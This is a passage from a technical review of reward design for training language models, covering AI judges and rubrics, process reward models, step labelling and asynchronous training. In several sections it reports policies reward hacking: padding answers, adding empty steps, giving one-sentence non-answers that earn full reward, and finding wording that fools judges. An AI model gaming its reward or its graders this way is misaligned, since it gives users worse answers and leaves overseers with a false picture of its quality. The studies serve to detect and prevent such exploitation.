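The three reference judges that defined what counted as good were also AI models, and they agreed with one another on 84% to 91% of criteria. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but a judge with a 6% error rate would pass such a check about 5% of the time. If the reference judges share a bias with the training judges, a policy that exploits it will appear to have improved. On finance and law, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and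 96% of them. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the extra length was useful or exploited the rubric.

### When weak judges do harm

*VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that compare answers with a reference, found that judges at or below 81% accuracy made a policy worse, while those at or above 92% improved it. By that rule, ten of the 12 judges in Plesner and colleagues' experiment should have done harm, but on the hard medical tasks only one of them made the 8B policy worse. One likely reason is that a rubric combines about a dozen verdicts on each answer, so some random mistakes cancel out, whereas one wrong verdict in a check against a reference reverses the whole reward.

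The length of training may also matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT oss 120B agreed on 92%. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

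With the weak judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% at the first check to 65% on medicine, and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, the share showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak judge.

On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Plesner and colleagues stopped their medical runs after about 100 steps and used roughly a fifth as many prompts. A judge that looks good enough in a short run may therefore fail in a longer one.

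The weak judge's mistakes followed a few patterns. It gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a passage that was on the right topic but missed the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Improving the judge therefore reduced exploitation but did not eliminate any type of it.

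Judging may also become harder as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger models. In another experiment they describe, policies trained on judges that reason before answering learned to write answers that fooled the stronger reference judge as well. Plesner and colleagues' method could not detect that kind of failure.

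A developer who can't afford a panel at every checkpoint may be able to use the policy to detect when its answers stop improving. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. When training is working, this gap keeps shrinking because the policy is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the judge's scores were still rising.

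### A good judge with a bad rubric

Accurate verdicts don't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The three frontier judges preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.1 points but lowered conciseness by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.9.

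About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on what an answer should contain, and less than 9% on errors and other faults it should avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but can hardly list every way it might mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains, so a rising HealthBench score, whether in this study or in Plesner and colleagues', doesn't guarantee better answers.

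*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the quality lost in training to adding up points across criteria. In its example, a reply first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters, and the points for minor criteria hide this failure. Giving points for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them recovered a third of the lost quality, without changing the wording of any criterion. Shortening the answers recovered almost none.

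### Why nine judges are worth about two

A majority vote among several AI judges would remove most of their individual errors if those errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer served as the standard.

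The judges tended to make mistakes on the same items. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured a correlation (φ) of 0.39 between judges, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. On two similar tasks, and on choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the nine judges were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

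The panel was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently. Its best member alone scored 71.8%, and on the other tasks the best member beat the panel by two to seven points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped.

Using models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two companies. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. A panel still has some value when a developer doesn't know which judge is best, because it beat its average member by about 4.5 points.

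Kohli's experiment measured ordinary mistakes on fixed items. A panel might be more useful against exploitation, because a phrase that fools one judge must also fool most of the others to earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested this during reinforcement learning.

### How often do people agree with one another?

Human raters also share errors, but less than AI judges do. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. Adding a second or third person therefore provides more new information than adding another model, but costs much more.

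An AI judge can replace a single rater more easily than a panel, as the modest agreement among HH-RLHF's annotators and GDPval's experts suggests. The automated GDPval grader matched experts on 66% of comparisons, nearly as often as the experts matched one another (71%). If its errors were independent of theirs, it was right about 75% of the time, and two of its verdicts carried more information than one expert's. The judge is also much cheaper, so the main reason to keep paying experts is that its errors are systematic.

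When given detailed criteria, the best AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues report this for each judge on their panel, using medical and science rubrics. The expert who writes the criteria has already done much of the judging, so AI can more easily replace the person who applies the criteria than the person who writes them.

### Tasks where judges still trail experts

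Research proposals are hard to judge by set criteria, since the value of the research may not be clear for years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the researchers who gave them reported strong confidence.

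Discussion and the confidence filter raised the researchers' estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Some early disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores raised the estimate to 77%. In that estimate, the two proposals' scores may come from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

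The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost all the other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5's rate was higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question when both answered the same one.

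With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the best model and the researchers is too large to dismiss as noise, though Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

Training AI judges on expert decisions may work better than waiting for more capable models. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven frontier models to judge the quality of research pitches in management, and on average they barely beat chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did better than both the frontier models and human experts. Those decisions are slow, careful feedback that editors and reviewers had already given, and a fine-tuned judge can cheaply apply what it learned from them. But it will learn the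 journals' biases too, and a policy trained against it could exploit those biases.

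## Is feedback on every step better than one grade at the end?

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in ten steps. The first three are right, the fourth has a sign error, and the other six follow correctly from the wrong value. With an outcome reward, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives the whole solution a zero. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, so if some other answers in the group are right, the update makes the three correct steps less likely along with the wrong one. A rater who labelled each step would approve the first three and reject the fourth.

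Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output made its result good or bad. Final grades can solve it slowly, because good steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a step that raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 30%. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 300 graded answers, whereas one accurate label on the step gives the same information immediately.

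Final grades don't help on problems that the model never gets right. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B produced only wrong answers to 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a large set of competition problems, and to 82.9% of those in a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

### Training a model to grade steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution by estimating the probability that the step is right, given the question and the steps before it. Developers train it on solutions with a label for every step. They then need a rule for combining the step scores into one score for the whole solution.

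The table applies four such rules to two solutions. The first is the ten-step solution with the sign error, where the PRM gives the fourth step 0.20 and each of the others 0.98. The second is a correct five-step solution where each step scores 0.95.

| Rule | Ten steps, one wrong | Five steps, all right |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 9.0 | 4.8 |

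The average barely separates the two solutions, and the sum prefers the wrong one because it has more steps.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and trained a process reward model (PRM) only on steps up to the first mistake. To test it, they had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They scored each solution by multiplying the PRM's estimates of the probability that each step was correct, then picked the solution with the highest score. That solution was right on 78.2% of the problems, a high score at the time.

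In a test on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model (PRM), which learns from feedback on each step, was compared with an outcome reward model, which learns from final answers alone. Each model picked one of 100 solutions to each question. The PRM's pick was right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%.

The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM instead of human labellers and trained every small reward model on the same solutions. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked better than those from checking the final answer, since that check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

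The most useful solutions to label were convincing wrong answers, which an existing PRM scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each, so labelling that mistake is sure to correct the PRM. In the small-scale experiments, labels on these solutions were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random ones. If the same ratio held for human labels, 800,000 of them would be as useful as about 2.1 million on random solutions. That remains a guess, because human labelling was too expensive to test this directly. Retraining the selection PRM during the process brought no further benefit and made the results unstable.

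Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. They also note that an earlier study of grade-school mathematics found step labels and outcome labels about equally effective.

### Labelling a step by trying to finish from it

Few developers can pay for hundreds of thousands of human step labels. The usual substitute is Monte Carlo labelling, which needs only problems with known answers. Starting from the end of a given step, a model writes N different completions of the solution, and a program counts how many reach the right answer. If M of them do, then:

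step score = M / N

A soft label is the fraction of a step's completions that succeed. A hard label counts the step as right if at least one completion succeeds. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 completions to label.

The method measures how likely the model is to succeed after a given step, which can differ from whether the step is right. In the algebra example, the model might notice the sign error in six of its eight completions, correct it and reach the right answer. The wrong step then scores 0.75 and gets the hard label "right".

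The opposite mistake, giving a correct step a low score, happens on hard problems. Suppose the third step of a geometry solution draws the line the proof needs, but the model can finish the proof only one time in ten. With eight completions, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail and the correct step scores zero. With 32, the chance falls to 3%. But more completions won't help if the model can't finish the proof at all, or if it keeps correcting other people's mistakes.

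Monte Carlo labels therefore contain systematic errors that depend on the model and the question. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones. Labels that placed the first mistake too early were concentrated on questions that the model seldom solved. When a strong mathematics model was used to produce the labels, they placed the first mistake too late mainly on questions that the model usually solved.

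A larger model does not necessarily give better labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often hard Monte Carlo labels matched human labels from Lightman and colleagues' dataset. For all seven models they tried, between 61% and 67% of the labels matched. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched 63%, slightly fewer than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

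### Human, AI and Monte Carlo labels compared

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of step labels by training one PRM on each and giving the PRMs two tests. The first was ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if the PRM does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. In the second test, each PRM chose the best of eight solutions.

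| Source of labels | Training examples | F1 at finding mistakes | Accuracy of best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge, same data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels from Lightman and colleagues | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, even though they covered less than a third as many examples as the Qwen team's own data. They also helped find mistakes in problems much harder than the ones the labellers had seen.

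The PRMs ranked differently when they chose among finished solutions, and none beat a majority vote over the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. This test scores a PRM on whether the solution it picks has the right answer, even if the reasoning is flawed. When the Qwen team checked a sample of right answers by hand, the share with flawed reasoning rose from 5% on grade-school problems to 43% on the hardest set. A PRM that correctly gives these solutions low scores can therefore have lower accuracy on this test.

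The team then applied a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the AI judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the data passed, and a PRM trained on it scored 46.3, almost the same as one trained on all the judge's labels. On a larger dataset, the filter cut 3 million examples to 1.5 million and raised the F1 score from 40.2 to 66.5. Monte Carlo labelling works differently from judging, so agreement between the two is probably more informative than agreement between two AI judges, which share many mistakes.

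The filter helped hard labels much more than soft ones, which reached only 49.3 on the same filtered data. A correct step on a difficult problem gets a low soft label merely because the model often fails later. Before filtering, both kinds of label scored 40.2, perhaps because the noise hid the difference.

Two other methods remove errors without a large judge. Ding and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and first measured how often it solved each question from the start. On questions where it did well, they accepted its right answers without checking the steps and generated completions only for the wrong ones. They also divided each score near the suspected mistake by the model's success rate on the question. If three of eight completions succeed on a question the model solves half the time, the score becomes 0.375/0.5 = 0.75.

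The labels tended to place mistakes slightly too late, so Ding and colleagues gave the steps just before the suspected mistake these adjusted scores rather than a firm "right". Their changes raised the F1 score from 19.9 to 59.1, and labelling took 6% of the computing that ordinary Monte Carlo labelling needs.

Xie and colleagues dealt directly with wrong steps that the model later corrects. A small AI judge checked each successful completion, and if the completion had corrected the step in question, it no longer counted as evidence that the step was right. This raised the F1 score from 30.4 to 44.3. They then trained the PRM several times, replacing a label with the PRM's own prediction whenever the two differed widely, which raised the score to 57.4. This second stage depends on most labels being right initially, because otherwise the PRM could learn a consistent mistake and spread it to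 correct labels.

All three methods scored above the 56.5 from human labels, by margins ranging from slight to large. The human labels may have been at a disadvantage because they described solutions by a different family of models. Still, the gains came mostly from removing systematic errors, and the Qwen team's filter worked by discarding half the data.

### When step scores become the reward

A process reward model (PRM) that is good at choosing among finished solutions can still be a poor training reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers, then added a PRM's score for each step to the reward.

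| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers plus outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Right answers plus sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers plus bounded step scores | 31.4% |

The policy had learned to pad its solutions with short, meaningless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, the PRM gave a step containing only the word "Solve" a score of 0.93, and later nonsense steps got between 0.12 and 0.20. These scores were all positive, and the reward added them up. A right answer earned 5 points and each step up to 1, so even at 0.2 each, 25 empty steps earned as much as a right answer. The 11.2% accuracy is from the end of the first pass through the data, and accuracy fell further after that.

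Gao, Xu and colleagues removed the incentive to pad solutions with extra steps in two ways. First, they subtracted a threshold from each step's score and capped the result at zero, so a step could lose points but never earn them. Second, they rewarded each step by its score minus the next step's score. These rewards add up to the first step's score, so extra steps don't increase the total. With both changes, the policy stopped padding its solutions, but it scored less than a point higher than one rewarded only for right answers.

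Scoring a solution by its worst step also removes the reward for padding. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this method, found that summing step scores led a policy to write out its thinking without solving the problem, whereas using the lowest score made training more stable. It reports an average accuracy of 49.3% with the process reward model (PRM) alone and 48.3% with a check of the final answer, but the PRM result was measured before the policy began to exploit the PRM. Adding final-answer reward in a proportion of one tenth kept training stable for 500 steps and raised the average to 53.3%.

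The minimum rule also creates an incentive to write nothing that could be wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, with only a PRM for feedback. With the Qwen team's PRM and the minimum rule, the policy reached a perfect reward within 100 training steps. It had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and its accuracy was zero.

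With a second PRM, Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's average reward on these problems was 0.246. The trained policy's was 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. So 43% of the gain had come from the wording alone, and the rest did not bring right answers either.

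Before training, the same kind of rewording had changed PRM scores by only about 0.02 on average, so a test on ordinary solutions would have suggested that style hardly mattered. During training, the policy found wording that those solutions did not contain. The experiment was harsh because the model could solve almost none of the problems and had few legitimate ways to raise its reward.

How well step-by-step feedback works seems to depend heavily on the policy's ability. When Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a final-answer reward, it solved 71.1% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. When they instead used the product of step scores as the reward, it solved only 31.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 92.3% with the first reward and 92.0% with the second. As with AI judges, the more capable policy had less to gain from exploiting the reward.

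Some exploits are easy to block once noticed. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies learned to follow a failed attempt with a different problem that was already solved, which earned full reward. Rules that required exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, stopped this. But when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the number of steps still grew steadily. Outside mathematics, Roberts reports that PRMs for general academic questions encouraged long, plausible reasoning that ended in wrong answers.

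DeepSeek decided against process reward models (PRMs) for R1 and used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. It gave three reasons: a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, automatic step labels were not good enough, and a policy would learn to exploit the PRM, which would then take a lot of compute to retrain.

### Letting the final check control the step scores

Methods from 2026 are designed to keep the detail of step scores without letting them override the final answer. The gate in Agrawal and colleagues' VeriGate is the simplest. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If every answer is wrong, training uses the PRM instead. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later scores, and the method compares these sums across the group. If every answer is right, the policy learns nothing from the group,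 as in ordinary GRPO.

The gate accounts for most of the method's safety. Adding it to the run that scored 31.2% on GSM8K raised the score to 71.0%, close to the full method's 72.1%. Removing the gate from the full method lowered its MATH-500 score from 41.6% to 34.0%.

Over a plain final-answer reward, the smaller model's average score on six tests rose 3.0 percentage points, from 24.8% to 27.8%, and more than two-thirds of that gain came from a single competition test. The larger model gained 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% for the smaller model, but this figure averages the relative gains on the six tests, which makes the improvement sound larger than it is.

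The gate also switches to the PRM on the hardest questions, where PRMs are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets. Comparing answers within a group cancels any bonus the PRM gives them all equally, but not a bonus for longer answers, since a solution with more steps has more scores to add up.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores in every group but limits what wrong answers can gain from them. In one example, a model has to maximize an expression with four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 0.75, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The reasoning is tidy, so the process reward model (PRM) scores it at 0.736. The method subtracts the average score of the wrong answers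 in the group, 0.643, which leaves a bonus of only 0.093. The bonuses for wrong answers average zero, but the policy still learns which of those answers the PRM scores higher.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with eight answers per question solved 74.9% of MATH-500. Training with a final-answer reward and 16 answers per question gave 69.7%. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds, which makes this gap more convincing than most in the field.

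Step scores can also help once the model can solve most of its training problems. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems with a final-answer reward. The share of answer groups that provided no training signal rose from about 40% to 69%, increasingly because every answer in the group was right. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, another competition set, peaked at 46.3%, then fell to 43.0%.

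Their remedy is a second advantage that compares right answers only with one another. An AI judge rates the reasoning in each as flawed, mostly correct or fully correct, so the feedback covers the whole process, not each step. With this method, accuracy rose to 51.3%. When the judge's rating was the only reward, accuracy reached 44.0% by training step 300. Answers then kept getting longer, and accuracy eventually fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps. Multiplying the rating by the final-answer reward prevented the collapse but gave only 46.7%, because GRPO's normalization made the differences between right answers too small to matter in groups that also contained wrong ones.

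Adding the step reward to the final-answer reward is less dependable than gating, because a high step score can still make up for a wrong answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that adding a final-answer reward did not reliably improve the final result or delay exploitation. With a process reward model (PRM) trained on labels, every policy exploited the reward even when the final answer counted too. A PRM trained without labels worked well for Qwen2.5-Math models, but Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop.

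Another option is to use process rewards early and then phase them out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video, a task that takes many turns. A judge rewarded good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on mistakes. When this process reward had a fixed weight, the agents did worse on all but one type of task than with the outcome reward alone. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell, probably because the agents used their limited turns on the habits instead of finishing the edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. On tasks that required precise cuts, the agents improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for the outcome reward alone.

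### Process and outcome rewards side by side

The table collects the studies that trained the same model with different rewards. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Study | Model size and test | Outcome reward only | Process reward only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Xu and colleagues | 1.5B, MATH | 30.6 | – | 31.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7B, average of several tests | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
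| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.1 | 31.2 | 72.1 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 7B, GSM8K | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 69.7 | – | 74.9 |
| Tan and colleagues | 7B, OlympiadBench | 46.3 | 44.0, then collapse | 51.3 |
| Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* | 0.5B, GSM8K | 53.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

Good combinations of process and outcome rewards scored between 0 and about 7 points higher than the outcome reward alone. Most of these numbers come from teams testing their own methods, so they probably overstate the benefit of combining. Process rewards alone scored anywhere from 40 points lower than the outcome reward to 10 points higher.

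The one large win for process rewards in Palandye and colleagues' experiment came from a program rather than a PRM. The program compared each calculation in the policy's solution with those in a written reference solution and rewarded the share that matched, with a penalty if the solution had more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. This reward is much harder to exploit than a PRM's score, but someone has to write a full solution to every training problem first. Once that slow, careful work is done, the program can reuse the solutions throughout training with almost no further effort.

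More weight on the process reward generally gave higher accuracy. A mixture with 90% process reward scored 61.1%, one with 50% scored 57.4%, and one with 10% scored 49.3%, which was worse than the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it had to answer without showing its reasoning, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of training.

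Higher accuracy did not mean better reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions from the policy trained on the process reward alone were logically sound, compared with 40% for the outcome reward and 60% for the mixture with 90% process reward. The process-only policy wrote about six more steps than the reference solutions, and some repeated or contradicted earlier ones. A solution's calculations could all match the reference even when the argument connecting them made no sense.

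## How much does a faster feedback loop help?

Two training runs with equally accurate labels can learn at different rates if one gets its labels sooner. A late label correctly describes an output from an older version of the policy, but the current version may no longer produce anything like it. Researchers call feedback "on-policy" when it concerns the current version's outputs.

Suppose a policy solves 50% of its problems by trial and error, 1% by algebra and 49% by other methods. After some training, it uses trial and error for 2%, algebra for 60% and other methods for 38%. A thousand labels on its old answers include only about ten on algebra, the method it now uses most. A developer can correct for this by weighting each label by how much more common its method has become, so an algebra label counts 60 times and a trial-and-error label 0.04 times. The weighted average reflects the new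 mix of methods, but ten labels carry 60% of the weight. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the thousand old labels give about as much information as 28 fresh ones. Weighting can't help with a method that the old policy never used.

### Training on answers from an older policy

Asynchronous reinforcement learning gives the cleanest measurements of latency's effect, because the same program grades every answer, however old it is. In a synchronous system, the policy writes a batch of answers, and the update waits for the longest one. An asynchronous system keeps some processors writing answers while others update the policy. This saves time, but the policy has changed by the time it learns from an answer. An answer's staleness is the number of updates made since the policy wrote it.

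Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, compared the two on competition mathematics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer directly and a 4-billion-parameter one to run code over several turns. The table gives each model's best average score across six tests within 300 training steps. The step times come from a separate timing test.

| Training method | Seconds per step | Direct answers | Several turns with code |
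|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 97 | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous | 26 | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, with filtering | 28 | 41.3% | 47.9% |

An answer becomes stale while the policy is writing it and while it waits in a queue. When the queue grows too long, the filter discards finished answers, starting with the stalest. Discarding by age alone could remove too many hard problems, because their answers tend to be long and the policy is updated more times while writing them. Li and colleagues therefore give less weight to staleness from the writing stage if the newer policy would have been about as likely to write the same answer. In the setting with code, filters with cruder rankings also recovered most of the lost accuracy, so keeping the queue short probably mattered more than choosing which answers to drop.

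The size of each missed update matters as well as the number. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models on answers from a copy of the policy that they refreshed every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of an update, and used no correction for staleness. The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward collapsed; the results were the same for both models.

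| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs collapsed when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was too large. This product roughly measures how far the policy moves between refreshes. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the interval therefore has to halve the learning rate, which can cancel the time saved by not waiting.

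Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. With 32 updates between refreshes, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from 32 updates to 320. Accuracy could improve before the collapse, and the slower run would have seemed safe at 300 updates. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the larger model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Most settings had one run each, and Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh, so the real pattern is probably less regular than the one in the table.

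Two other papers also report that stale answers do harm when nothing corrects for them. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), using each batch of answers for 16 updates instead of 4 lowered average accuracy for all three algorithms tested. *GAC* (2026) reports that plain GRPO collapsed at a staleness of 32. At a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B scored 4 to 5 points below its on-policy result of 53.8% with existing corrections, but reached 53.7% with a new method that monitors whether successive updates push in the same direction.

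Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further, refreshing the answers only four times in 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 times when they ran standard GRPO. With the usual clipping limits, the policy soon moved so far from the old answers that clipping blocked much of the update, and accuracy levelled off. With looser limits, the policy learned quickly at first but then collapsed.

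Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to answers that had scored below their group's average. Training makes the opening of such an answer less likely, until the policy would almost never write it. GRPO corrects each token separately, so it keeps penalizing the later tokens at full strength, even though the policy would no longer reach them. The researchers therefore drop a below-average answer once any of its tokens becomes extremely unlikely, for example less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the old policy wrote it. With this rule and the looser limits, four of five models did as well as or better than they did with standard GRPO, and training was 1.5 times as fast on average.

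Without corrections, a staleness of 8 to 32 can ruin a run, but with them a staleness of about 1,000 can be harmless. All these experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, so an old answer's grade stays valid. The algorithm only has to allow for the change in the policy, whereas with a reward model the grades become outdated too.

### Updating after every 64 comparisons

In RLHF, developers can collect all the human comparisons before training or keep collecting them as the policy improves. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that methods that learn from the current policy's answers clearly outperform those that learn from a fixed dataset. Neither the quality of the fixed dataset nor its coverage of possible answers could explain the gap alone. Policies trained on fixed data became better at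 telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good answers.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also from Google DeepMind, measured how many labels a faster loop could save. They trained Gemma 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The policy wrote answers to each prompt, and a simulated rater chose between two of them. They compared four methods:

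- Offline training collects every comparison on the starting model's answers, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic training stops after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the data so far, and uses the new policy to write the next answers.
- Online training adjusts the reward model and then the policy after every batch of 64.
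- Uncertainty-guided training also updates after every batch, but chooses which answers to compare. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater sees the pair whose outcome the reward model is least sure about.

To measure that uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts which answer the rater will prefer. The rater sees the pair on which these predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the method chose "positive" against "neutral" and avoided pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where the rater's choice would provide almost no information.

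The uncertainty-guided method matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of about $1.30 per human preference example, that would cut the labelling cost from about $260,000 to about $26,000.

The tenfold saving comes from both faster updates and better-chosen comparisons. Asghari and colleagues credit both with large gains but give no separate figure for online updating. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter commentary on the results, notes that periodic and plain online training both helped but did not match the uncertainty-guided method. Periodic training was the same as offline training until its first refresh at 25,600 comparisons, so it could hardly have helped at 20,000.

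Even the gain from plain online training didn't come from speed alone. The online method also trained the policy on the best and worst of 16 answers, as scored by the reward model, whereas the offline method used random pairs. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive number to every reward to prevent a problem with earlier online methods, which improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented the decline, but gave worse results.

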